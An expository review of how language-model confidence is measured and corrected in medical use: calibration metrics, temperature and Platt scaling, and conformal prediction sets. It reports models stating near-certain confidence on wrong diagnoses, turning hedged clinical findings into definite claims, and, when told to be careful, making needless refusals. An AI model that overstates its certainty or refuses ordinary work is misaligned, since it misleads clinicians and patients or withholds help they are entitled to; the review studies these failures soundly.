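# Making Language Model Confidence Valid and Interpretable: Calibration, Prediction Sets and Model Consensus

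## What model confidence is and how it is judged

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns in the text it learned from. Model confidence is a number attached to one of its answers as a sign of how likely that answer is to be correct. Any such number, called a confidence signal, can come from the model's internal calculations, from a percentage the model states in its text, or from a comparison of several answers to the same question. Researchers study whether the number is accurate and whether the person who receives it can use it. Many of the tests come from medicine, because a firmly worded diagnosis can lead to surgery even if it is wrong.

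One such patient was a 73-year-old woman who fell at home and came in the next day with a painful, swollen knee. She had had a total knee replacement three years earlier and had walked without difficulty since. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave her X-ray and history to seven AI systems and asked for the definitive diagnosis and the best treatment. An orthopaedic surgeon and a review panel of nineteen physicians judged that all seven failed. Most of the answers named a fracture around the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, although all seven systems had the same X-ray. Two recommended a second knee replacement, which was not at all needed according to the grading notes. The surgeons had picked the collection's 32 cases to be hard, so the overall pass rate of 21% does not estimate everyday performance. It is more worrying that no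 system expressed doubt, asked for better imaging or declined to answer in any case that it failed.

A clinician given one of those seven answers would want to know how often similar answers are right, whether this one is less likely to be right than the answer about the previous patient, which other diagnoses are still possible, and whether another film would settle the diagnosis. The wording of the answer does not help her answer these questions. Models even remove doubt that a human author had expressed. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three models summarised and revised clinical documents, and they turned roughly two in five of the hedged findings they kept into definite claims.

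### Where a confidence signal comes from

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score $z_k$, called a logit or log-score, for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, set out:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

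The program then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The random draws are one reason the same question can get different answers. Nothing in this loop computes the chance that the finished diagnosis is true. Anyone who wants that number has to estimate it from one of three other sources.

**Token probabilities.** On a multiple-choice question, confidence can be read fairly directly from the probabilities of the option letters. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) applied softmax to the log-scores that two small open models gave to those letters alone. If the log-scores for A, B, C and D were 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities would be 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The answer would be A, with confidence 0.61. The researcher still has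 to decide which tokens to count. One of the two models, the Arabic-centred Jais, often answered with an Arabic letter rather than a Latin one. On Arabic questions, the Latin letters received only about half of the total probability, and counting both alphabets raised the share to 93%.

Confidence is harder to measure in free text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The model was quite unsure about the first token, "Ant", but nearly certain about the rest, because few other words begin that way. The wrong diagnosis averaged 0.754 over all five tokens, a score that mostly reflects how predictable the spelling was after "Ant".

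Some companies do not release token probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) had to leave the Claude and Gemini models out of its 2024 tests for this reason. The probabilities can also become less reliable as a model is developed. According to Mattei and Loureiro, after the first phase of training a model's probabilities match how often it is right reasonably well, both for the next token and for whole answers. Later reinforcement learning and reasoning at length before answering make the match worse.

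The simplest way to obtain a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. Bentegeac and colleagues had nine models answer 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing examination and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Nearly all the ratings were multiples of five above 80, whether the answer was right or wrong. Those models were of the GPT-4o generation, but newer models can also be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test outside medicine, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models rated their confidence on 318 skin cases, and each model's average was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5.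 The ratings hardly changed with the difficulty of the case, and their correlation with the dermatologists' own confidence was only 0.05 to 0.18.

**Agreement among repeated samples.** If a model answers the same question ten times with random sampling on, and seven of the answers name the same fracture, the self-consistency of that answer is 0.7. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) measures uncertainty as one minus the share of samples that match the majority answer. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but every extra sample requires another run. It also measures only how consistently the model gives one answer rather than others. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only reported symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but the model repeatedly answers "flu" because flu is the common case, so the consistency score is high.

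*Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues that the stated percentage is the easiest of these to deploy because it works with any model and anyone can read it. It also acknowledges that, without further training, the percentages are a poor match for how often the model is right.

### Valid and interpretable

That trade-off between validity and interpretability runs through the whole subject. A confidence signal is valid if some stated property of it holds at the stated rate. For example, if answers marked 80% are supposed to be correct 80% of the time, one can collect those answers and count how many are correct. A signal is interpretable if the person using it can say what it means and act on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% is interpretable but not valid. Many of the more elaborate scores built from token probabilities have the opposite weakness. They may rank answers quite well, but a doctor cannot use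 the information that an answer has a perplexity of 1.8 (an inverse measure of how probable its tokens were).

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, explain that a 20% chance of pneumonia and a 90% chance call for different clinical actions, and that the word "pneumonia" alone does not distinguish between them. They also warn against treating the probability that the next word is "pneumonia" as the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The first is a fact about text, while the second depends on how common the disease is and on what the examination showed, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

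Even a valid percentage needs a reference class, the set of cases it describes. A confidence of 70% means that among cases like those in the test, answers with this number were correct seven times in ten. If the test consisted of exam questions, the percentage applies only to exam questions.

### The measures

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Write $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, $y$ for the correct one and $c$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

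$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid c = p) = p$$

No finite test can check every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin $B_m$ they compare average confidence with accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over $M$ bins and $n$ answers, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

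The best possible ECE is zero. Researchers choose the number of bins, so small differences between papers mean little. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses ten, and Mariya uses fifteen. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions each and asked for their confidence as a percentage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 0.060, GPT-5 0.063, Gemini 2.5 0.094 and GPT-4o 0.127. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration.

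ECE counts a gap between confidence and accuracy the same whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that always states 90% confidence and is always right has an ECE of 0.10, yet it makes no errors. The formula therefore does not support Boie and colleagues' claim that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten recommendations is confidently wrong.

The Brier score works on single answers instead of bins. Let $o_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not:

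$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and confident errors raise it the most. An error at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, and an error at 60% adds 0.36. A second version, which Mariya uses, adds up the squared differences over all the answer options and runs from 0 to 2, so its scores are not comparable with those of the first. A uniform guess among four options scores 0.75 on this version. Before any correction, Mariya's small models scored worse than uniform guessing in both languages. Among current models, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than models of the previous generation.

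Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the confidence signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

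Confidence scores can have an ECE of zero and still not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, a model answers 100 questions, attaches 90% confidence to every answer and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is 0.20. Relabelling every answer 70% makes confidence equal to accuracy and lowers the ECE to zero. However, a clinician still cannot use the scores to tell the 70 correct answers from the 30 incorrect ones. AUROC stays at 0.5 because every answer has the same score.

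Suppose instead that a model also gets 70 answers right, but assigns 90% confidence to 60 of the questions, getting 54 right, and 40% confidence to the other 40, getting 16 right. Its ECE is also zero, but the other measures of its confidence improve.

| Confidence signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate if the model answers only 60 questions, the surest where confidence differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
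| 90% on all 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 30% on average |
| 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 30% on average |
| 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 10% |

The Brier score depends on both properties. Relabelling lowers it by 0.04, the square of the calibration gap, and separating the easy questions from the hard ones lowers it by another 0.06. The score is a good single summary but a poor diagnostic tool, because a middling score could come from a weakness in either property.

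Gao and colleagues tested two open models that behaved much like the relabelled model. They asked Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B whether each of 660 hospital patients had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The token probabilities for "yes" were always between 0.323 and 0.337, and on average they ranked patients no better than chance. The ECE was 0.07 for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, and 0.21 or more for heart failure, which 11% had. The probabilities were practically the same for both conditions, but they looked better calibrated for sepsis because its prevalence happened to be closer to them. Both models are now old, but ECE can mislead in the same way for a newer model.

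On exam questions, token probabilities carry information about whether a model's answer is correct. Bentegeac and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 for token probabilities, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for the confidence percentages that models stated. GPT-4o had the highest AUROC on both measures.

The last column of the table is an example of selective risk, the error rate among the cases a system answers after deferring the rest to a person. Selective risk depends on how the signal ranks the cases, so a constant signal cannot lower it. In Mariya's English test, the model Qwen2.5-7B got 44% of all questions wrong, but only 10% of the fifth on which it was most confident. Somebody else has to answer the other four fifths.

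Coverage applies when a system returns a prediction set, a list of candidate answers, in place of a single one. It is the share of cases in which the list contains the correct answer. A system that promises 90% coverage is valid if the truth is on the list in at least nine cases out of ten. Listing every possible disease would achieve that trivially, so the length of the list matters as well. (Papers on deferral also use "coverage" for the share of cases that a system answers, which is a different quantity.)

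### Uncertainty in the case and uncertainty in the model

A confidence of 60% can arise in two ways. The information about the patient may be too thin or ambiguous for even the best reader to single out one disease, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Or the information may be sufficient but the model may lack the knowledge or skill to use it, which they call epistemic uncertainty. A clinician would respond to aleatoric uncertainty with another question or test, and to epistemic uncertainty with a better reader. The uncertainty about the knee X-ray was probably epistemic, since Sharma and colleagues describe their cases as material that a surgical trainee should be able to handle.

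Exam questions mostly hide the first kind because they include all the information needed to answer. Ren and colleagues therefore had two models, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, diagnose 583 cases from 1% of the information, then 20%, and so on up to all of it. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the amount of information. A useful confidence signal should rise with accuracy, and GPT-4.1's stated percentage did so closely, with correlations above 0.98 on all three datasets. Several signals from Llama-3.1's token probabilities also did so on exam cases, but much less reliably on doctor-patient dialogues. Each correlation is based on only six points. The correlations also describe averages, so a signal can rise with the amount of information and still fail to identify which patients were misdiagnosed.

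Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried two other ways of creating uncertainty, using 500 exam questions and five models, including GPT-5. They first added warnings that clinical details might be missing, which barely changed accuracy. This is weak evidence of a failing in the models, because the questions had not changed and the answers were as well supported as before. In a second, stronger test, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models chose this option, but others kept choosing wrong options with high confidence.

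A model can be better at diagnosis without being better at noticing that evidence is missing. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tests models on psychiatric diagnosis, releasing the evidence in stages. Frontier models made the most accurate diagnoses but still committed to them too early. Instructing models to be careful mostly replaced premature diagnoses with needless refusals.

A model that does well on most cases can still be overconfident on ambiguous ones. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was, if anything, too cautious overall. In most conditions it was always right, but its average confidence was between 75% and 85%. In moderate cases where signs of Alzheimer-type disease competed with signs of depression, its accuracy dropped to 44% and its confidence only to 73%. That condition had just nine trials, so the figures are rough.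 Doctors might turn to the model for help with such cases, but an ECE over the whole test would have hidden the overconfidence by averaging across all conditions.

There are three main remedies for unreliable model confidence. The most direct is to correct the model's probabilities after training, using cases with known answers. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the log-scores by one fitted number. Conformal prediction returns a set of candidates instead of a single answer, using a cutoff that makes the set contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. Model consensus gives the same case to several different models and treats their agreement as a sign that an answer is correct.

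## Correcting the stated probability

Post-hoc calibration leaves a trained model unchanged and fits a rule that corrects its probabilities. Supporters argue that a correct probability is the most useful thing a doctor could get from a model, because the doctor can act on it directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one cancer diagnosis with a probability of 0.91 and another with 0.54. Cancer is the leading diagnosis in both cases, but the right action may differ.

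### The treatment threshold

Suppose that a doctor has to treat a patient or leave them untreated, and no further test is available. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let $B$ be the benefit of treatment to a patient who has it, and $H$ the harm of treatment to a patient who does not, both measured in the same units. The expected gain from treating is

$$pB - (1-p)H$$

which is positive when

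$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

This fraction is the treatment threshold. If the benefit is 3 units and the harm is 1, the threshold is 1/4, so the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of disease is above 25%.

Suppose the model gives a patient a 40% chance of having the disease. Treatment seems to gain 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units on average. If only 15% of patients given this probability have the disease, treating them loses an average of 0.4 units each. If 30% had it, the model would still be overconfident, but treatment would be the right decision. Miscalibration does harm when it puts a patient on the wrong side of the threshold, and an average such as the expected calibration error (ECE) does not show how often that happens.

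In the cancer example, the same formula gives different thresholds for a biopsy and an operation. A biopsy does little harm, so its threshold is low and both patients probably need one. If an operation would harm a healthy patient twice as much as it would help a sick one, its threshold is 2/3, and only the patient at 0.91 is above it. The threshold applies to the probability of the disease, wherever the disease ranks on the model's list. A cancer ranked second with a probability of 15% may still warrant a biopsy, but many calibration methods only try to correct the probability of the top answer.

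A score that ranks patients well but is not a probability cannot be compared with the threshold. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) go further and call ranking less useful in deployment than calibration. Yet of the two models in their motivating example, both right 90% of the time, they prefer the one whose confidence flags its errors, which requires ranking errors below correct answers. Doctors using the threshold need both calibration and ranking, since if they see the same probability for every patient, they will treat all of them or none.

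### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides every log-score by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$\pi_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In this example, a model gives options A to D the log-scores 4, 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ these stay the same, and their exponentials are 54.6, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 65.7, so A gets a probability of 54.6/65.7 = 0.83. At $T = 2$ the log-scores become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 12.8, so A gets 0.58.

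| Option | Log-score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| B | 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| C | 1 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 concentrates them. The options keep their order, so the model's answer and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction of the log-scores guarantees this. They also show that the log-scores are unnecessary, because raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same numbers.

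To choose $T$, researchers take $n$ labelled cases and minimise the negative log-likelihood, where $y_i$ is the correct answer to case $i$:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_{y_i}(T)$$

The lower the probability the model gave the correct answer, the more that case adds to the loss. For example, suppose ten questions all have the log-scores above, and the correct answer is A on six of them, B on two, C on one and D on one. The loss is 1.29 at $T = 1$, 1.10 at $T = 2$ and 1.13 at $T = 3$, and it is lowest very close to $T = 2$. At that temperature the model's confidence in A is 0.58, close to its accuracy of 0.60. At $T = 1$ its confidence was 0.83, and the four errors accounted for most of the loss.

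The method fails if the labelled cases contain no errors. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fit pushes confidence towards 100%. Such confidence would be right for a model that never errs, but a small sample can be free of errors by luck. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the options within a question, but it can change how different questions rank by confidence. Answer A above had a probability of 0.83 against three other options, and a temperature of 2 lowered it to 0.58. If another question has only two options and the top one also has 0.83, the same temperature lowers it to 0.69. Temperature scaling can therefore change the AUROC of a multiple-choice test, although $T$ is not fitted for that purpose.

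### Correcting a percentage

When a company hides the log-scores and probabilities, the stated percentage is often all that is left to correct. If $c$ is the stated probability that the answer is right, we can correct it by dividing its log-odds, $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, by a temperature $T$. A stated 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and at $T = 2$ the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. No temperature, however high, can bring this 90% below 50%, because dividing its positive log-odds by $T$ leaves them positive.

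This is a real limit for weak models that state high confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models of up to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions built around common misconceptions. Gemma3-1B got about a quarter of the science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature only lowered this to 0.262, close to the gap between 50% and its accuracy. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set ran into the same floor. (Temperature scaling of the log-scores for four options has a lower floor, 25%.)

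Platt scaling removes the floor by adding a second fitted number. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns log-odds back into a probability, the corrected confidence is

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

In Platt scaling, $a$ has the same effect as $1/T$, and $b$ shifts every answer's probability up or down. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -2$, a stated 90% becomes 29%. It lowered Gemma3-1B's ECE to 0.030.

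Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting rule under which a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected one, without assuming a smooth curve. For example, a model might state 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% equally often and be right 50%, 70%, 60% and 80% of the time. The accuracies at 85% and 90% are in the wrong order, so the method pools the two groups and assigns both 65%. Histogram binning sorts the cases by confidence, cuts them into bins of equal size and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. The recipe in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten cases per bin. Isotonic regression has no such minimum, so a few lucky answers can determine one of its corrected confidences.

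The best method depends on the data. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted all four methods to half of the stated confidences of two 3-billion-parameter models and tested them on the other half. Before correction, the four combinations of model and question set had ECEs between 0.18 and 0.57. Platt scaling brought all of them below 0.04. Temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling on one combination but left the other three at 0.25 to 0.30. Histogram binning did well on one combination but raised the ECE of another from 0.176 to 0.232. Shen found Platt scaling and isotonic regression about equally good on ECE, but isotonic regression merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five. A hospital that defers less certain answers to a doctor would then have fewer thresholds to choose from.

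These corrections don't need many labelled cases. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 on school mathematics problems, although the number needed changed on harder question sets. A correction fitted on question set X might work on Y even though one fitted on Y failed on X. The larger problem in Shen's results is poor discrimination. The AUROC of the stated percentages was between 0.47 and 0.66, and Platt scaling did not change it because a strictly increasing rule cannot change the order of the answers.

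### Why the probabilities need correcting

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and solve problems. Pretrained models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single token is the whole answer, but reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method, made their calibration worse. The usual references for this are a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4.

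*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) offers an explanation that also covers free-text answers. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that follows. Suppose that on some questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer on those questions would lower the penalty. Pretraining tends to find such easy improvements, so the mismatch should disappear. The argument requires the model to be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how often it will arrive at each answer.

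They tested this in more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence, a form of self-consistency. Nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, even the smallest. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one trained further on example answers, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers people preferred. The third version was less well calibrated than the other two.

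Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, also disturbed calibration, as the condition predicts, because a model usually cannot predict its answer before it has worked through the problem. Pretrained models that reasoned about school mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the same problems and overconfident on a harder set, much of it at competition level. Lowering confidence in every case would therefore make some of these errors worse, so the correction has to be based on labelled cases of the relevant kind.

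Newer training methods have the same side effect. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training makes models too confident in wrong answers, and that the changes that raise accuracy conflict mathematically with those that improve calibration. Separating the two goals during training improved calibration while keeping accuracy about level with that of a standard method. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) examines models that reason at length. After reinforcement learning, their confidence became informative only once they had committed to a line of reasoning. After on-policy distillation, another training method, confidence was useful early but could later become higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A correction fitted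 at one point in the reasoning may therefore be wrong at another.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a buyer cannot look up how poorly calibrated these models are. They also point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. This works against calibration, because a model trained to score well on these benchmarks should always guess.

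### One temperature or many

The best temperature for a general-purpose model depends on the kind of question. In Shen's tests, the stated percentages of Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on those about misconceptions. Fitting a temperature for each task requires labelled cases from that task, which a hospital trying out a new use may not have.

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks with known answers to train a small additional network that estimates the temperature for a new task from unlabelled questions. The network predicts a temperature from the language model's internal representation of each question, then averages the predictions to give one temperature for the task. The paper tested it on Llama-2-Chat 7B, now an old model, with exam questions from 57 subjects, leaving the tested subject out of training each time. The average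 ECE fell from 0.260 to 0.078. A single temperature fitted on the other subjects gave 0.119, and temperatures fitted with the tested subject's own answers gave 0.062. The network added about 0.5% to the running time. It beat ordinary temperature scaling only when fewer than about thirty labelled cases were available. Giving each question its own temperature worked slightly worse than averaging.

Adaptive temperature scaling predicts a separate temperature for every token. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) reason that only a few tokens in a sentence convey facts, while a single temperature has to suit all of them. Their extra network layer lowered the ECE of the same Llama-2 model on exam questions from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature lowered it only to 0.270. This comparison overstates the adaptive method's advantage,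 because the team fitted both corrections on general instructions and answers, not on exam questions. In the Thermometer tests, a single temperature did much better when fitted on other exam subjects. The adaptive method's main achievement was to work on a different kind of text from the one it was fitted on.

The adaptive method did not keep its lead on short free-text answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted both kinds of correction to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. A single fitted temperature generally gave the best calibration and discrimination. They attribute this to filler words, which a flexible correction can learn to fit without improving the meaning. On questions about a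 given passage, the fitted temperature raised one model's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.78, while the adaptive method reached only 0.58. The change can be this large because the temperature is applied before the model answers, so it affects which answers the model produces and how often they agree. The corrections described earlier change only the probability assigned to an answer the model has already given.

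### Retraining the model instead

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed model may have no temperature that suits every subject, and that it is better to retrain the model until one temperature suits them all. Its method, CALM, uses bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The inner problem adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the training answers well. The outer problem adjusts temperature-like numbers (a scale and a shift for each token) to make the model's predictions on separate questions as spread out as possible. This discourages overconfidence, while the inner problem stops the model from becoming uniformly unsure. Because CALM changes the weights, it is not a post-hoc method.

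They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, some of them medical. They fitted the corrections on general instructions in one setting and on questions of the same kind as the test in the other.

| Model | ECE before correction | Temperature, other data | CALM, other data | Temperature, matching data | CALM, matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
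| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

When the temperature was fitted on data that didn't match the test data, CALM beat temperature scaling on three of the four models, and temperature scaling made two models worse than no correction. When the data matched, temperature scaling did better on all four. CALM improved Mistral's calibration the most, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. A hospital that can label some of its own cases therefore has little reason to retrain a model for calibration. CALM is more attractive to a developer who cannot know where the model will be used.

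### Next-word probability and the probability of disease

All these methods start from a number produced by the model and assume that it is informative about the case. Gao and colleagues question that assumption, objecting that the probability of a word is not the probability of a disease. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their position paper, concerns the pre-test probability, which is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result is known. Doctors combine this chance with the accuracy of the test, so an error in the pre-test probability carries through to the final diagnosis.

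The token probabilities for heart failure were about 33% for every patient, but only 11% of patients had it. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of people without the condition. After a positive result, a patient who started at 11% has a 53% chance of heart failure. Starting from 33% would overstate that chance as 82%.

The team wrote out each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments as text and gave the models no examples. Physicians who had reviewed the charts supplied the true diagnoses. Besides reading the tokens for "yes" and "no", the team asked each model how likely the disease was. The stated percentages also ranked patients about as well as chance, with an average AUROC of 0.509, and were badly calibrated for heart failure, with ECEs of 0.59 for Mistral-7B and 0.77 for Llama3-70B. A conventional classifier trained on the numbers in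 the same records did better on all three diseases, with an ECE of 0.10 for heart failure.

With enough labelled patients from the same hospital, a calibrator such as Platt scaling or binning could partly fix this. It would map a token probability of 33% to 11%, the share of patients with that token probability who have heart failure. The corrected number would estimate how common the disease is among such patients, rather than how likely the next word is, which answers the objection that the model lacks information about local prevalence. But nearly every patient would get the same 11%. The doctor would then treat almost nobody at a treatment threshold of 25% and almost everybody at 5%, a decision the doctor could have made from the prevalence alone.

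No rule applied to the final number can restore information that the number lacks, even if the information exists elsewhere in the model. Gao and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' internal representations of the records, and it came close to the conventional classifier on sepsis. The models therefore held some information about the patients' condition that the probability of "yes" did not reflect. Recovering it required training a new classifier on labelled patients, which is more work than fitting one or two numbers.

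The stated percentages also depended on the prompt's wording. Adding the patient's sex to the description reduced Llama3's ECE for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01. Sex does not predict heart failure well enough to explain so large a drop, and the model probably began to state low percentages for nearly everyone. A correction fitted to the first prompt would have badly distorted the percentages from the second. A calibrator is reliable only for the model, prompt and kind of patient it was fitted on, so it can fail when a hospital's patients change.

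The numerical results come from two old models that had to interpret long lists of measurements, so they do not show how a current model would perform. The distinction between the probability of a word and the probability of a disease still applies to any model. Sharma, Patel and colleagues accept this distinction and try to get a better probability by having the model write imaginary case descriptions for each candidate diagnosis, then measuring which ones resemble the real patient's. A doctor can supply the prior probability of each disease, so the calculation explicitly includes prevalence. On published case reports with seven possible diagnoses, the method's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.760 for the model's softmax probabilities. The models were small, and the method has to generate many descriptions for each patient unless a further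 network learns to imitate the result.

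## Returning a set of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to decide which answers belong in the prediction set. Unlike post-hoc calibration, it does not change the model's probabilities. It works with any model that can score the possible answers. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed the method in the 1990s.

### The case for a list

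To make a differential diagnosis, doctors list the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, then narrow the list with questions and tests. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, argue that a prediction set fits this practice better than a single diagnosis with a score. In their example, an ordinary classifier labels a skin lesion "basal cell carcinoma" with a score of 0.51. A prediction set might also include squamous cell carcinoma at 0.27 and seborrheic keratosis at 0.13. Seborrheic keratosis is harmless and the other two are cancers, so the doctor can see the need to test whether the lesion is cancerous.

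The team also interviewed four clinicians from one large hospital system. A radiologist with 15 years' experience did not want to see "83% or 87%" and asked only whether a result was good enough. Two possible uses for prediction sets emerged from the interviews. Doctors have to rule out bleeding in the brain before giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, because the drug would worsen it. A prediction set that does not include bleeding might help them rule it out. An emergency department could also prioritise patients whose sets include a critical condition. The four interviews cannot show that prediction sets improve decisions, but *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) did find a benefit in a randomised trial.

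The other argument for sets is that their coverage does not depend on the model's probabilities being right. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, give this as the reason the method suits neural networks. A simpler method, which does depend on the probabilities, is to list answers from most to least probable until their probabilities total at least 90%. In the temperature scaling example, the first two of the four options total 0.94 at a temperature of 1, so the list has two answers. At a temperature of 2 they total only 0.79, so the list needs a third. Neither list can be trusted to contain the truth 90% of the time unless its temperature happens to make the probabilities right.

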